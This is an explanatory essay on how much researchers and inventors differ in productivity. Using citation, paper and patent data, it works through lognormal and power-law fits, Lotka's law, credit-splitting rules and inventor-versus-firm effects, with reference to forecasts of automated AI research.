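# How Much Researchers Differ in Productivity, and How Many Ordinary Ones Equal a Top One

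## What does it mean to say one researcher is worth ten?

Scientists, inventors and programmers differ a great deal in how much they produce. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on performance at work, Daniel and Todd use a fitted model to estimate that, among physicists with long publishing careers, the most-cited fifth receive about half of all citations. Productivity dispersion is how widely people doing the same kind of work differ in what they produce per unit of time and resources. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley compared rates of publishing and patenting at several large research institutions, and most later work has also relied on counts of papers, citations and patents.

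People often express such differences as a single multiple. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, mentions the "10× researchers" whom Silicon Valley admires. Daniel and Todd found an unsourced Netflix slide that rates the best people in creative work at ten times the average, and a press report of a Google executive who claimed a 300-fold difference between programmers. Netflix did not say what it was measuring, while the Google executive was referring to the value of the work, not its quantity.

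The claim that one researcher is worth ten can refer to at least three quantities. The top-to-median ratio is a top researcher's productivity divided by that of the median researcher in a stated group. The replacement number is how many median researchers it takes to achieve together what the top researcher achieves. The pay ratio compares what the two earn or, more loosely, what their work is worth in money to their employers.

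Forecasters of automated AI research have to distinguish between these, because how much an AI system as good as the median researcher would add depends on how many such systems it takes to match one top human. That number matters for forecasts like *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which gives dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Pay is a poor guide here. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold gap in pay came from a hundredfold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher might speed up research far more than simulating an average one, but the gap in quality may be much smaller.

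### Output, replacement and pay

Suppose an ordinary surgeon succeeds at a hard operation on 40 patients in every 100, and a top surgeon succeeds on 80. The top-to-median ratio is two. If surgeons are scarce, each can operate on 100 patients a year, and many more patients are waiting, then two ordinary surgeons treat 200 patients a year and save 80, as many as the top surgeon saves alone. The replacement number is therefore also two.

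Now suppose there are only 100 patients and plenty of surgeons, and nobody can have the operation twice. Two ordinary surgeons who divide the list save 40 people between them, and ten ordinary surgeons also save 40. The top surgeon would save 80, which no number of ordinary surgeons can match, even though the top surgeon is still only twice as good as each of them. Surgeons' hours were scarce in the earlier case, but here patients are. Research includes both kinds of work, and Epoch AI argues that AI laboratories resemble the town with too few patients, because limited computing power caps the number of experiments they can run.

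The replacement number can also fall below the ratio in recorded output. If the top surgeon owes part of her record to a better-equipped hospital, an ordinary surgeon who took over her post would save more than 40 in 100 patients, and fewer than two might be enough to replace her. This is why the definition of productivity holds time and resources equal, though published counts rarely do.

A surgeon twice as skilled as another could earn the same or fifty times as much. In the town with 100 patients, a rich patient would offer the top surgeon far more than twice the usual fee, because hiring two ordinary surgeons would not give the same chance of survival. A public hospital with a fixed salary scale might pay the top surgeon and an ordinary one the same. Epoch AI similarly claims that an AI researcher twice as good as the median could earn far more than twice as much.

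### Percentiles and the bell curve

The median researcher in a group is the one in the middle when everyone is ranked by productivity. A researcher at the 90th percentile outproduces 90% of the group, and one at the 99.9th percentile outproduces all but one in a thousand. A few very productive people raise the average but not the median, so "ten times the average" is usually a bigger claim than "ten times the median".

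Many human traits roughly follow a bell curve, or normal (Gaussian) distribution. Most people are close to the middle, and the numbers fall quickly and symmetrically on both sides. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. On any bell curve, the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the median, the 99th is 2.33 above, and the 99.9th is 3.09 above. This distance from the median, measured in standard deviations, is called z.

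People at the top of a bell curve can be only slightly above the median. The standard deviation of height among adult American men is about 4% of the average, so a man at the 99.9th percentile is only about 13% taller than the median man. Output in routine work varies more, but still modestly. Daniel and Todd put the 99th percentile of output at 1.4 times the median for jobs such as carrying mail and 1.7 times for jobs such as cooking.

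### The lognormal distribution

A bell curve arises when many small influences add up, but in research they seem more likely to multiply. A scientist needs to find a good problem, design a workable experiment, carry it out and write it up, and weakness at any stage reduces the value of the others. Someone 20% better than the median at each of these four stages would be about twice as productive overall (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). With ten such stages, they would be about six times as productive.

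Shockley proposed that productivity in his laboratories was the product of many factors. If those factors are independent, productivity tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which its logarithm follows the bell curve. This is because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards the bell curve. On the original scale, the distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of high values. Downey's *It's Levels* illustrates this with Brian Scalabrine, a retired professional basketball player who played talented amateurs one against one and won by a combined 44 to 6. Scalabrine said he was much closer to LeBron James than the amateurs were to him.

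One number fixes every ratio in a lognormal distribution. It is the standard deviation of the logarithm of productivity, or log spread, written σ (sigma). A person z standard deviations above the median has a log productivity of μ + σz, where μ is the median's log productivity. Subtracting μ leaves σz, and undoing the logarithm gives the ratio:

productivity at a percentile ÷ productivity at the median = exp(σ × z)

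Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With σ = 0.42, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is exp(0.42 × 3.09) = exp(1.30), or about 3.7, times as productive as the median researcher. With σ = 1, a researcher at the 99th percentile is already exp(2.33), or about 10, times as productive as the median.

| Log spread σ | 90th percentile ÷ median | 99th ÷ median | 99.9th ÷ median | Share of output from the top 1% |
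|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 10 | 22 | 9% |

The last column comes from the same bell curve. The top 1% begins at z = 2.33, and its share of total output equals the area under the curve beyond 2.33 − σ. For σ = 1, that is the area beyond 1.33, or about 9%. With σ = 1, a researcher at the 99th percentile, who only just makes the top 1%, produces ten times the median, while the average member of the top 1% produces about fifteen times the median.

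Values of σ between 0.7 and 1 occur in real data. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline*, collected the articles published in six leading journals, in most cases from 1958 to 2008. They split credit for each paper equally among its authors and added up each author's credit within each journal. For most authors the totals fitted a lognormal distribution, with σ of 0.7 for *Cell* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 0.9 for *Science*, and 1.0 for *Nature*, *Physical Review Letters* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

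### Power laws and the far tail

Petersen and colleagues found that the most prolific authors in those journals, those above one or two full paper shares, followed a power law rather than the lognormal. In a power law, the number of people above a given level shrinks by the same factor each time the level doubles. Among the top *Nature* authors, about 30% remain after each doubling. Under a lognormal with σ = 1, the fraction that remains gets smaller with each doubling. Of the people above 4 times the median, 23% are also above 8 times, but of those above 16 times, fewer than 10% are also above 32 times.

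Assuming a power-law tail instead of a lognormal one makes little difference at the 99th percentile but roughly doubles the estimate for the best researcher in a thousand. The fitted values for *Nature* imply that the 99th percentile is about 10 times the median with a lognormal tail and about 12 times with a power-law tail. At the 99.9th percentile, the ratios are 22 and roughly 45.

Data seldom settle which assumption is right. Daniel and Todd cite a reanalysis by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman of 24 data sets in which earlier papers had claimed a power law. In only one of the 24 did a power law clearly fit better than every rival distribution. Even people who agree on a power law can get different estimates of the top's share. Two standard software packages, applied to the number of weeks authors spent on the *New York Times* bestseller list, gave exponents of 2.08 and 2.20. The top 1% of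 authors account for 71% of all the weeks with the lower exponent and 46% with the higher one.

### Why "best to worst" means little

Some of the most striking multiples compare the best person in a group with the worst. This ratio grows with the size of the group even when the underlying spread stays the same, because a larger group is more likely to include extreme people at both ends. With σ = 1, the typical ratio is about 22 in a group of ten, 150 in a group of a hundred and 650 in a group of a thousand. With σ = 0.42, the ratios are 3.6, 8 and 15. Studies of different sizes could therefore report very different multiples for the same kind of worker. The ratio also becomes infinite if one person finishes nothing.

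Comparing the record-holder with the median solves only part of this problem. In *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, Downey plots people's weights, which are close to lognormal, and marks the largest value expected in a sample of each size. The heaviest people weighed even more than expected. Daniel and Todd imagine people walking into a room one by one. Each new tallest person beats the last by a smaller margin, while each new richest person beats the last by a larger one, so the first billionaire may well arrive before anyone worth half a billion. For a quantity that behaves like wealth, how good "the best in the world" is depends on how many people there are, so a ratio is useful only with the top researcher's percentile.

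The median can also fail as a basis for comparison. In one of Daniel and Todd's data sets, about three quarters of startup founders ended up with nothing, so the median was zero and the ratio of any successful founder to the median is infinite.

### Which population?

The ratio often depends more on who is counted than on the formula. Many people publish one or two papers, finish a doctorate and leave science. Including them lowers the median, which raises the ratio of top researchers to the median. The citation estimate at the start of this section used only physicists who had published at least ten papers over at least twenty years. Among them, the 99th percentile wrote only 3.8 times as many papers as the median.

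Two different multiples can both be correct for the same scientist, because each uses a different comparison group. Only about 8% of *Nature* authors had built up the equivalent of at least one single-authored paper in the journal. Daniel and Todd calculate that the 99th percentile of this 8% has 9.5 times the paper shares of the group's median. The same scientist has roughly 50 times the paper shares of the median among all *Nature* authors, which is about a quarter of a paper.

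If productivity in a field is lognormal with σ = 1 and a laboratory hires only from the top tenth, without mistakes, its median employee is at the field's 95th percentile and is 5.2 times as productive as the field's median researcher. An employee at the laboratory's 99th percentile is at the field's 99.9th, and is 22 times as productive as the field's median researcher but only 4.2 times as productive as the laboratory's median employee. If productivity followed a power law instead, the ratio between the laboratory's 99th percentile and its median would be the same as in the whole field, because cutting off the lower part of a power law leaves the ratios between percentiles unchanged. Daniel and Todd noticed that more heavily selected groups in their tables tended to have heavier tails, though they did not know how generally this holds.

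The same ambiguity affects the term "median-level AI researcher", which means an AI system that does research as well as the median human researcher in some population. In the lognormal example, a system that matched the field's median would be about a fifth as productive as one that matched the laboratory's median.

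## How unequal is scientists' output of papers and citations?

### Lotka's inverse-square law

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted how often individual scientists appeared in two reference works. For chemistry, he used the names under A and B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a periodical that summarises papers. For physics, he used Felix Auerbach's tables of the field's history up to 1900. These listed only outstanding contributions, so Lotka hoped this count would reflect quality as well as volume. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) gives the totals as 6,891 chemists with 22,934 entries and 1,325 physicists with 3,398. Of the chemists, 57.9% had one entry, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346.

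Lotka noticed that the number of people with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 people with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and 6 with four. To find what share of all authors publish only once, add up the series:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

Authors with one paper therefore make up 1/1.645, or about 61%, of all authors. Lotka's law is a power law whose exponent need not be exactly 2. Lotka estimated it at 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, objected to later investigators extending the law to the humanities.

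An exact inverse-square law would give the most prolific authors a very large share of all papers. The number of authors with n papers would be proportional to 1/n², so their combined output would be proportional to 1/n. Authors with 100 to 200 papers would then write about as many in total as the far larger group with 10 to 20.

Lotka estimated his exponents by plotting the percentage of authors against the number of papers on logarithmic axes and fitting the best straight line. A power law is a straight line on such a plot, and its slope gives the exponent. The lines accounted for 99% of the variation in the chemistry data and 98% in the physics data. Bensman and Smolinsky point out that statisticians now consider this method unreliable. Lotka also left out chemists with more than 30 entries and physicists with more than 17, because there were too few of them to give stable percentages.

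The omitted authors accounted for 17% of the chemistry entries and 13% of the physics ones. A strict inverse-square law with the same maximum would have given them 38% and 23%. Lotka's law therefore describes ordinary authors well but exaggerates the output of the most prolific. Output was still very concentrated. At most 123 chemists can have had over 30 entries each, so fewer than 2% of the chemists accounted for 17% of the entries.

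### Power law or lognormal?

Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, used a stricter test. They counted the papers each author had published in each of 14 journals and fitted a power law to each journal's counts. They then generated 5,000 artificial data sets from each fitted curve and measured how much each set differed from the curve by chance. They rejected the curve if the real data differed from it more than 95% of the artificial sets did.

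The power law did not fit any of the 14 journals, in most cases because the real data had fewer extremely prolific authors than it predicted. A power law that drops off faster for the most prolific authors fitted three journals, including *Science*. The Yule–Simon distribution, which arises when people who have already published are more likely to publish again, fitted two. Neither fitted the other nine. Delabays and Tyloo discarded a lognormal distribution because it fitted the data poorly.

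This seems to contradict Petersen and colleagues, who fitted a lognormal to most authors and a power law to the top 8% or so. One reason is that the two teams counted papers differently. Delabays and Tyloo gave every co-author credit for a whole paper, so the lowest possible score was one, which was also the most common score in a typical journal. A lognormal peaks above its minimum, so it fits such data poorly. Petersen and colleagues split the credit among co-authors, and most authors ended up with less than one paper. For the top 8%, they estimated the exponent of a power law, which does not show that a power law fits better than other distributions.

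Perc (2010), in *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields*, analysed 86,443 publications since 1970 by 8,359 Slovenian researchers. Citations to individual papers followed a power law, with exponents between 2.4 and 3.1, but researchers' scores on measures such as the h-index did not. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. A lognormal distribution best fitted the scores for the country as a whole, while an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than a lognormal, fitted the scores of chemists and of staff at one large institute.

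The h-index rises roughly with the square root of a person's citations, so it shrinks the gaps between people. That does not explain why Perc found no power law, because the square root of a quantity with a power-law tail also has a power-law tail. He also reports no power law in total citations per researcher. However, only about eight of the 8,359 people are above the 99.9th percentile, too few to determine the shape of the far tail.

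Even the power law for individual papers is disputed. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, argue that citations to papers are lognormal and only look like a power law near the top. They simulated 150,000 papers from a lognormal distribution and fitted a power law to the most-cited 1%. The power law matched the simulated data over a long stretch and clearly diverged only for about the 20 most-cited papers.

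They also point to a pattern that many researchers have reported. About 70% of papers have fewer citations than average. Another 21% fall between that average and the average of the papers above it, and the remaining 9% have more. A lognormal distribution with σ = 1 produces almost the same split (69%, 21% and 10%).

Citations are more unequal across careers than across papers. Petersen and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its journal and year, then split them among co-authors as they had done with papers. At the top of the ranking, about 35% of authors above a given citation threshold are also above twice that threshold, compared with about 25% of papers. The physicist Steven Weinberg received 313 citation shares from 49 papers in *Physical Review Letters*, where the average career received 0.61. One highly cited paper can also put someone near the top. J. M.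 McCord ranked third in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with a single paper, ahead of people who had published dozens there.

### The share held by the top 1%

*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) analysed 26 million papers by 4 million authors in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The most-cited 1% of authors received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, when the average member of this group had 21 times as many citations as the average author. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

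If citations per author were lognormal, a 21% share for the top 1% would imply a σ of about 1.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.72, close to the actual value. An author at the 99th percentile would have about 34 times as many citations as the median author, and the top 10% would hold about 59% of all citations. The same calculation for 2000 gives 18 times as many and 49%.

The trend varied between fields. According to Nielsen and Andersen's supplementary data, concentration rose by 29% in clinical medicine and 12.5% in biology, but by less than 2% in chemistry and mathematics. It fell by 7% in computer and information sciences, though the data included only about 15,000 papers from that field, compared with 9.6 million from clinical medicine.

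Citation inequality can fall among papers while rising among scientists. *The Memory of Science* (2016) attributes a fall in inequality among papers to a drop in the number that nobody cites. This is consistent with Nielsen and Andersen's finding, because a scientist who signs more papers can gain a larger share of citations even if citations are spread more evenly across papers.

A small share of papers receives a large share of citations. *A Century of Science* (2017) estimates that the top 1% of papers from any given year receive about 25% of that year's citations. In *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2017) found that the top 10% of papers from 2010 accounted for nearly half of citation impact. The share was 68.5% in the humanities and 40.6% in agricultural sciences.

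One much-quoted figure makes highly cited work look more concentrated among a few scientists than it is. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) cites a 2014 study by Ioannidis and colleagues of 15.2 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published every year, but 87.1% of papers with more than 1,000 citations had at least one author from this group. A paper with ten authors counts towards the 87.1% even if only one of them belongs to the group, and the other nine may have done most of the work.

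The fits for *Nature* by Petersen and colleagues imply that the top 1% of authors hold about 16% of paper credit but roughly a third of citation credit. These estimates assume that the power-law tail continues to the very top, so they are too high if the real tail is thinner, as Delabays and Tyloo's results suggest.

| Study | What it counts | Credit for co-authors | Share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
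| Lotka's chemists, from Bensman and Smolinsky | Entries, 1907–1916 | Senior author only | Top 2% or fewer: 17% |
| Lotka's physicists, from Bensman and Smolinsky | Outstanding contributions up to 1900 | Senior author only | Top 2% or fewer: 13% |
| Petersen and colleagues | Papers in *Nature*, career totals | Split equally | Top 1%: about 16%; top 10%: about 44% (implied by fit) |
| Petersen and colleagues | Citations to *Nature* papers, career totals | Split equally | Top 1%: about a third; top 10%: about 70% (implied by fit) |
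| Nielsen and Andersen | Citations, all fields studied | Full credit to each | Top 1%: 14% in 2000, 21% in 2015 |
| Nielsen and Andersen | Citations, without physics | Split equally | Top 1%: 14.7% in 2000, 19.6% in 2015 |
| Bornmann and Leydesdorff | Citations to papers from 2010 | Not applicable | Top 10% of papers: nearly half |

### How counting rules change the answer

Suppose the head of a laboratory is an author on 20 papers a year, each with nine co-authors, while a mathematician writes two papers a year alone. If every author gets full credit, the laboratory head is ten times as productive. If co-authors split the credit equally, each scientist gets credit for two papers. Neither rule measures how much of the work each author did. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that an equal split gives too little credit to the main contributors and too much to the others. Lotka credited only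 the senior author, and noted that the output of someone like Abderhalden was not really the work of one person.

The choice of how to credit coauthors matters most where teams are large. Papers in *Physical Review Letters* had 9.1 authors on average, compared with 3.5 in *Nature*. Delabays and Tyloo's charts for two physics journals have spikes made up of members of ATLAS and CMS, two huge experiments at the CERN particle physics laboratory. Each member received full credit for every paper their collaboration published.

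Co-authorship also accounts for part of the rise in citation inequality. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that the most-cited scientists in Nielsen and Andersen's data published more over the period, while ordinary scientists published slightly less. But according to *Young Male and Female Scientists*, the top 1% did not become more productive if credit for each paper is split among its co-authors, and their papers did not have more impact on average. They co-authored more papers with more people. Co-authorship cannot account for the whole rise, because outside physics the top 1%'s share of citations still rose by about five percentage points with credit split this way.

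Measured inequality also depends on whether people who publish only once are included. Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Larivière (2023), in *A global perspective on the social structure of science*, found that 33% of authors in Scopus, a large database of publications, had written only one paper, far below Lotka's 58%. They credited every co-author and followed people for up to 25 years, whereas Lotka credited one author per paper over ten years. Excluding the one-time authors from Lotka's chemists would remove 58% of the people but only 17% of the entries, raising the average from 3.3 entries per person to 6.5.

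People who never publish have an even larger effect. Slovenia had 30,630 registered researchers, including laboratory staff and people no longer active, but only the 8,359 in Perc's study had a publication in the database he used. The median registered researcher had none, so a ratio to the median is meaningless, as it was for the startup founders.

Subtracting a minimum threshold can also inflate ratios. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (October 2026) compares inequality at eight universities. It includes only scientists with at least 500 citations and subtracts 500 from each person's total. Someone with 10,500 citations has 10.5 times as many as someone with 1,000, but after the subtraction the ratio is 20. Shares calculated this way are not comparable with Nielsen and Andersen's.

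Scientists differ more in citations than in papers, partly because a person's total citations equal their number of papers multiplied by their average citations per paper. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The skewness of scientific productivity*, studied 17.2 million authors in 30 fields and found that these two factors were uncorrelated. When independent lognormal quantities are multiplied, the variances of their logs add. If the log of each factor has a standard deviation of 1, the log of total citations has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The 99th percentile would then be 27 times the median for citations, compared with 10 times for papers.

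Combining fields has a similar effect, because some fields cite much more than others. If σ is 1 within every field and the fields' typical citation counts have a σ of 0.7, the combined σ is about 1.22. The ratio of the 99th percentile to the median rises from 10 to 17, although nobody's standing within their own field has changed. Combining generations causes the same problem. According to *A Century of Science*, papers published before 1950 averaged fewer than two citations after 20 years, while those published before 1995 averaged ten. This is why Petersen and colleagues compared each paper only with others from the same journal and year.

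Career totals also mix productivity with career length. A scientist who publishes one paper a year for 30 years has ten times the total of someone who does so for three years, though both were equally productive while they worked. Akbaritabar and colleagues found that 36.8% of authors had published in only one year. To avoid comparing students with professors, Petersen and colleagues removed the roughly 25% of authors whose careers in a journal seemed to have begun before the data did or to be still under way. Counting a single year avoids differences in career length but makes the results depend more on chance. If two scientists each average one paper a year, one may publish none and the other three in the year counted.

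## How unequal are inventors in patent records?

Many researchers in industry publish few papers, but their inventions are often patented. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the owner must publish how it works. Each patent lists the inventors, the owner (usually their employer), the filing date and earlier related patents. Anyone studying productivity can therefore count each inventor's patents and the later patents that cite them.

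### Identifying inventors and their employers

US patents give an inventor's name and place of residence but no identity number, so anyone counting patents per person has to decide whether the John Smith on a 1995 patent is the John Smith on a 2003 one. Database builders make this decision with software that compares details such as co-inventors, owners, places and technical fields. Errors especially distort the top of the distribution, because merging two John Smiths creates one inventor who looks too prolific, while splitting one person's patents between two identities hides a prolific inventor.

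Patents do not directly record where an inventor works. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco (2026), in *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated*, assume that inventors work each year for the firm that owns most of the patents they applied for in that year. This misses some moves, because an inventor who joins a new firm and never patents there appears never to have left the old one.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell and co-authors, 2019) links US patents to tax records. *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) links more than 760,000 US inventors to the Census Bureau's job records. Akcigit and Goldschlag found that inventors hired by a large established firm earned 12.6% more than those hired by a young firm, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. They suggest that established firms sometimes hire inventors for strategic reasons and then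 leave their ideas unused. An inventor's record can therefore get worse because of an employer's decision.

In the linked data, just over 88% of "superstar inventors", those with the most impactful patents, were among the top 10% of earners between 2000 and 2016, and nearly 19% were in the top 1% (U.S. Census Bureau, *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents*, 2026).

### Patents per inventor

Even within one company, a few inventors have many more patents than the rest. In *Patent Bibliometrics*, Narin (1994) counted semiconductor patents at four electronics companies. Over eight years at Xerox, 119 inventors had one patent, 16 had two, 10 had three, and one had 18. Lotka's inverse-square law would predict about 30 inventors with two patents and 13 with three. Narin concluded that the distribution might be somewhat steeper for patents than for papers, meaning that prolific inventors are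 rarer than prolific authors. These counts cover only one technology over eight years, so they may miss an inventor's other patents.

Counts that cover whole careers are less unequal. PatentWorld's *Career patterns, serial innovation, and inventor survival*, a page on an independent website that charts US patent data, reports that 43% of inventors have only one patent and that the most prolific 12% account for 61% of all patent output. PatentWorld also reports that the top 5% of inventors accounted for 63.2% of the patents granted in 2024. That share is more concentrated, but it covers a single year. It may also include every patent with at least one top inventor on the team, which would inflate it in the same way as the 87.1% figure for highly cited papers.

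Guccione and Roldan-Blanco used 6.2 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2018, which named 3.2 million inventors. The median inventor had two patents, the average was 4.98, and the most prolific had 5,850. If patent counts are lognormal, the average divided by the median equals exp(σ²/2), so these figures imply a log spread σ of about 1.35. An inventor at the 99th percentile would then have about 23 times as many patents as the median inventor. This is a rough estimate because patents come in whole numbers. If the underlying median were 1.5 instead of 2, the multiple would be about 37, and if it were 2.5, about 15.

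These counts give each inventor on a patent full credit for it. The totals imply an average of about 2.6 inventors per patent, so splitting the credit equally would reduce the average inventor's total from 4.98 to 1.95. The US patent office's *Progress and Potential* (2019) splits credit this way to measure women's share of patenting.

Much of the gap in career totals comes from how long people keep patenting. If 12% of inventors hold 61% of the output, their average total is about 11 times that of everyone else. But PatentWorld's *Superstar concentration, prolific inventors, and citation impact* reports that in 2024 the top 12% averaged 3.3 patents each and other inventors averaged 1.3, a ratio of only 2.5. These annual averages seem to include only people who received a patent that year, so they leave out the years in which ordinary inventors produced nothing. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco's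 figures show that inventors applied for a patent in fewer than half of the years between their first and last patents.

### The value of a single patent

A patent count gives a slightly better door hinge the same weight as a successful new drug, so economists have tried to estimate what individual patents are worth. Harhoff, Scherer and co-authors surveyed patent holders, while Kogan and co-authors (2017) used the rise in a company's market value on news of a patent to estimate what investors think the patent is worth. But patent holders have to guess the price of something they may never have tried to sell, and share prices exist only for listed companies and move for many other reasons.

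Economists disagree about whether the most valuable inventions follow a power law or a lognormal distribution. Sornette and Zajdenweber argued for a power law in *Economic returns of research*. They had no good data on the returns to research, so they used cinema revenue, because films also depend on talent, money and luck. Their results are therefore weak evidence about patents. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* earned more than $868 million, almost forty times as much as the film ranked 100th. Their fits for 1977 to 1994 imply that about 35% of the top films that earned more than a given amount earned at least twice that amount.

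As with citations, it is hard to tell whether patent values follow a power law or a lognormal distribution. The most valuable 1% of patents would hold about a fifth of the total value under either a power law with the exponent Sornette and Zajdenweber found for films or a lognormal with σ = 1.5. The most valuable one in 10,000 would hold 4.6% under that power law and 1.3% under that lognormal, but a survey of a few thousand patents might include none from that group.

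Whatever the shape of the distribution, large differences in value between patents create large differences between inventors, even if all inventors are equally able. Suppose that every inventor files five patents, and that each patent has a 2% chance of being worth $100 million and is otherwise worth $1 million. About 90% of inventors will have no $100 million patent and will each hold patents worth $5 million in total. The other 10% or so will have at least one, and together they will hold about 70% of the total value. An inventor at the 99th percentile will have 21 times as much as the median inventor, purely through luck.

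Luck matters less for inventors with many patents. If everyone filed 50 patents instead of five, the total patent value of an inventor at the 99th percentile would be only three times the median. But the median inventor has two patents, so for most inventors total patent value is a poor measure of skill.

Citations are a common measure of a patent's value, and they are more unequal than patent counts. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco found that, in years when an inventor applied for at least one patent, the standard deviation of the number of patents was 1.3 times the average, while for citations received within five years it was 5.5 times the average. PatentWorld reports that patents granted in 2015 to the top 12% of inventors averaged 9.8 later citations, compared with 5.7 for other inventors' patents. Chance does not obviously explain this difference, because if value were pure luck, inventors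 with more patents would not have better ones on average. The top inventors may be more skilled, but they may also work in fields or companies whose patents attract more citations.

### Separating the inventor from the employer

An inventor at a rich laboratory may file more patents because of the laboratory. Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, tried to separate the inventor's influence from the firm's using 37 years of US patents. According to NYU Stern, where two of them teach, the data cover more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. The method, which economists Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis developed to study wages, relies on people who change employer.

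Suppose Ana files four patents a year at company X, then moves to company Y and files two. The drop suggests that working at X adds two patents a year compared with working at Y. Ben has always worked at Y and files one a year, one fewer than Ana filed there. Carla has always worked at X and files five, one more than Ana filed there. Carla would therefore file two more patents a year than Ben if they worked at the same company. The raw gap between them is four patents a year, with two due to the difference between the people and two to the difference between the companies.

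Economists do this for all inventors and companies at once by fitting an equation:

output in a year = inventor effect + firm effect + year effect + measured characteristics + chance

The inventor effect is the part of a person's output that stays the same from one company to the next, and the firm effect is what a company adds to the output of everyone who works there. Inventors at different companies can be compared only if people's moves link those companies, either directly or through a chain of other companies.

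Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that about 26% of inventors had changed firms. Inventor effects explained 18% to 37% of the variance in output, depending on the measure, and firm effects explained 2% to 7%, so most of the variance came from neither. The researchers concluded that inventors' human capital (their abilities and knowledge) was 5 to 10 times more important than firms' capabilities.

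Liu, Mao and Tian (2023), in *The role of human capital*, used the same method on about 200,000 inventors between 1970 and 2003. They also examined whether inventors explored new areas. They called a patent exploratory if at least 60% of the patents it cited were new to the company, meaning the company had neither filed nor cited them in the previous five years. The table gives the share of the explained variation, which leaves out what the equation could not explain.

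| Study | Measure of output | Inventor effects | Firm effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Patents per year | 53% | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations per patent | 62% | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Proportion of patents that are exploratory | 50% | 38% |
| Guccione and Roldan-Blanco | Citations to patents applied for that year | 87% | 8% |

Companies matter much more for the direction of research than for the number of patents. Liu et al. argue that colleagues with different backgrounds help one another find and select unusual ideas.

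The table's percentages are shares of the explained variation, so they are larger than inventors' share of all variation. In Liu and colleagues' data, inventor effects accounted for 53% of the explained variation in patents per year but 28% of the total. Some of that 28% is luck, because the data contain about six years per inventor. Even if all inventors were equally able and each year's output were independent, their six-year averages would differ by chance, and these differences would account for about a sixth of the total variation.

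Adding inventor effects to a model of patents per year raised its adjusted R-squared by 8.4 percentage points, while adding firm effects raised it by 1.9. Adjusted R-squared measures how much a model explains, with a penalty for the number of effects it estimates. Even after that penalty, inventors mattered more than four times as much as firms. Both increases leave out part of the influence of inventors and firms, because the model already included each inventor's patents over the previous three years and each firm's size and research spending.

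With a log spread of 1.35, the 99th percentile is 23 times the median. If inventor effects made up 18% to 37% of the variance of the logarithm, their own log spread would be 0.57 to 0.82, because the log spread is the square root of the variance. The ratio would then fall to between 4 and 7. This rough calculation mixes annual data with career totals. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a career, so the lasting part of the gap could be larger.

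### What the method cannot identify

An inventor effect includes talent and anything else a person takes from job to job, such as reputation, contacts, a specialism in which companies patent heavily, or enough seniority to be named on other people's inventions. It therefore doesn't show whether lasting differences between inventors reflect ability or past advantages. Companies also get no credit for choosing good people, because those people's output counts towards the inventor effects.

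Economists estimate firm effects less precisely when fewer inventors change company. Only 16% of inventors in Liu and colleagues' data ever moved, and about a quarter of the companies had no movers. The problem was severe in states whose courts had made it harder for employees with trade secrets to join other firms. After those rulings, inventor effects on patent counts appeared to be 225 times as important as firm effects, but the standard error was 493, so the estimate was almost meaningless.

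Inventors also choose when and where to move. *Inventor Returns and Mobility* (Harhoff, Heller and Momtaz, 2024) found that German inventors were more likely to move just before a patent filing than shortly after one. If an inventor did most of the work at the old company, the new company would still get credit for the patent. Studies that infer employers from patents also miss the moves of inventors who stopped patenting afterward, so they may underestimate how much a bad employer can reduce an inventor's output.

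The equation also assumes that a company helps all its inventors equally, because it adds the inventor effect to the firm effect. But an inventor might do well only at a company that suits them. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a separate effect for each pairing of inventor and company, which explained very little more. They also got similar results for inventors who worked alone, so colleagues' contributions to shared patents do not seem to drive the main finding.

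Liu and colleagues also found that productive inventors tended to join companies where their colleagues were productive but the company itself added relatively little to their output. They suggest that these inventors give up some output for higher pay. If so, raw patent counts understate the differences between inventors, because the best ones get less help from their companies.

### What patents miss

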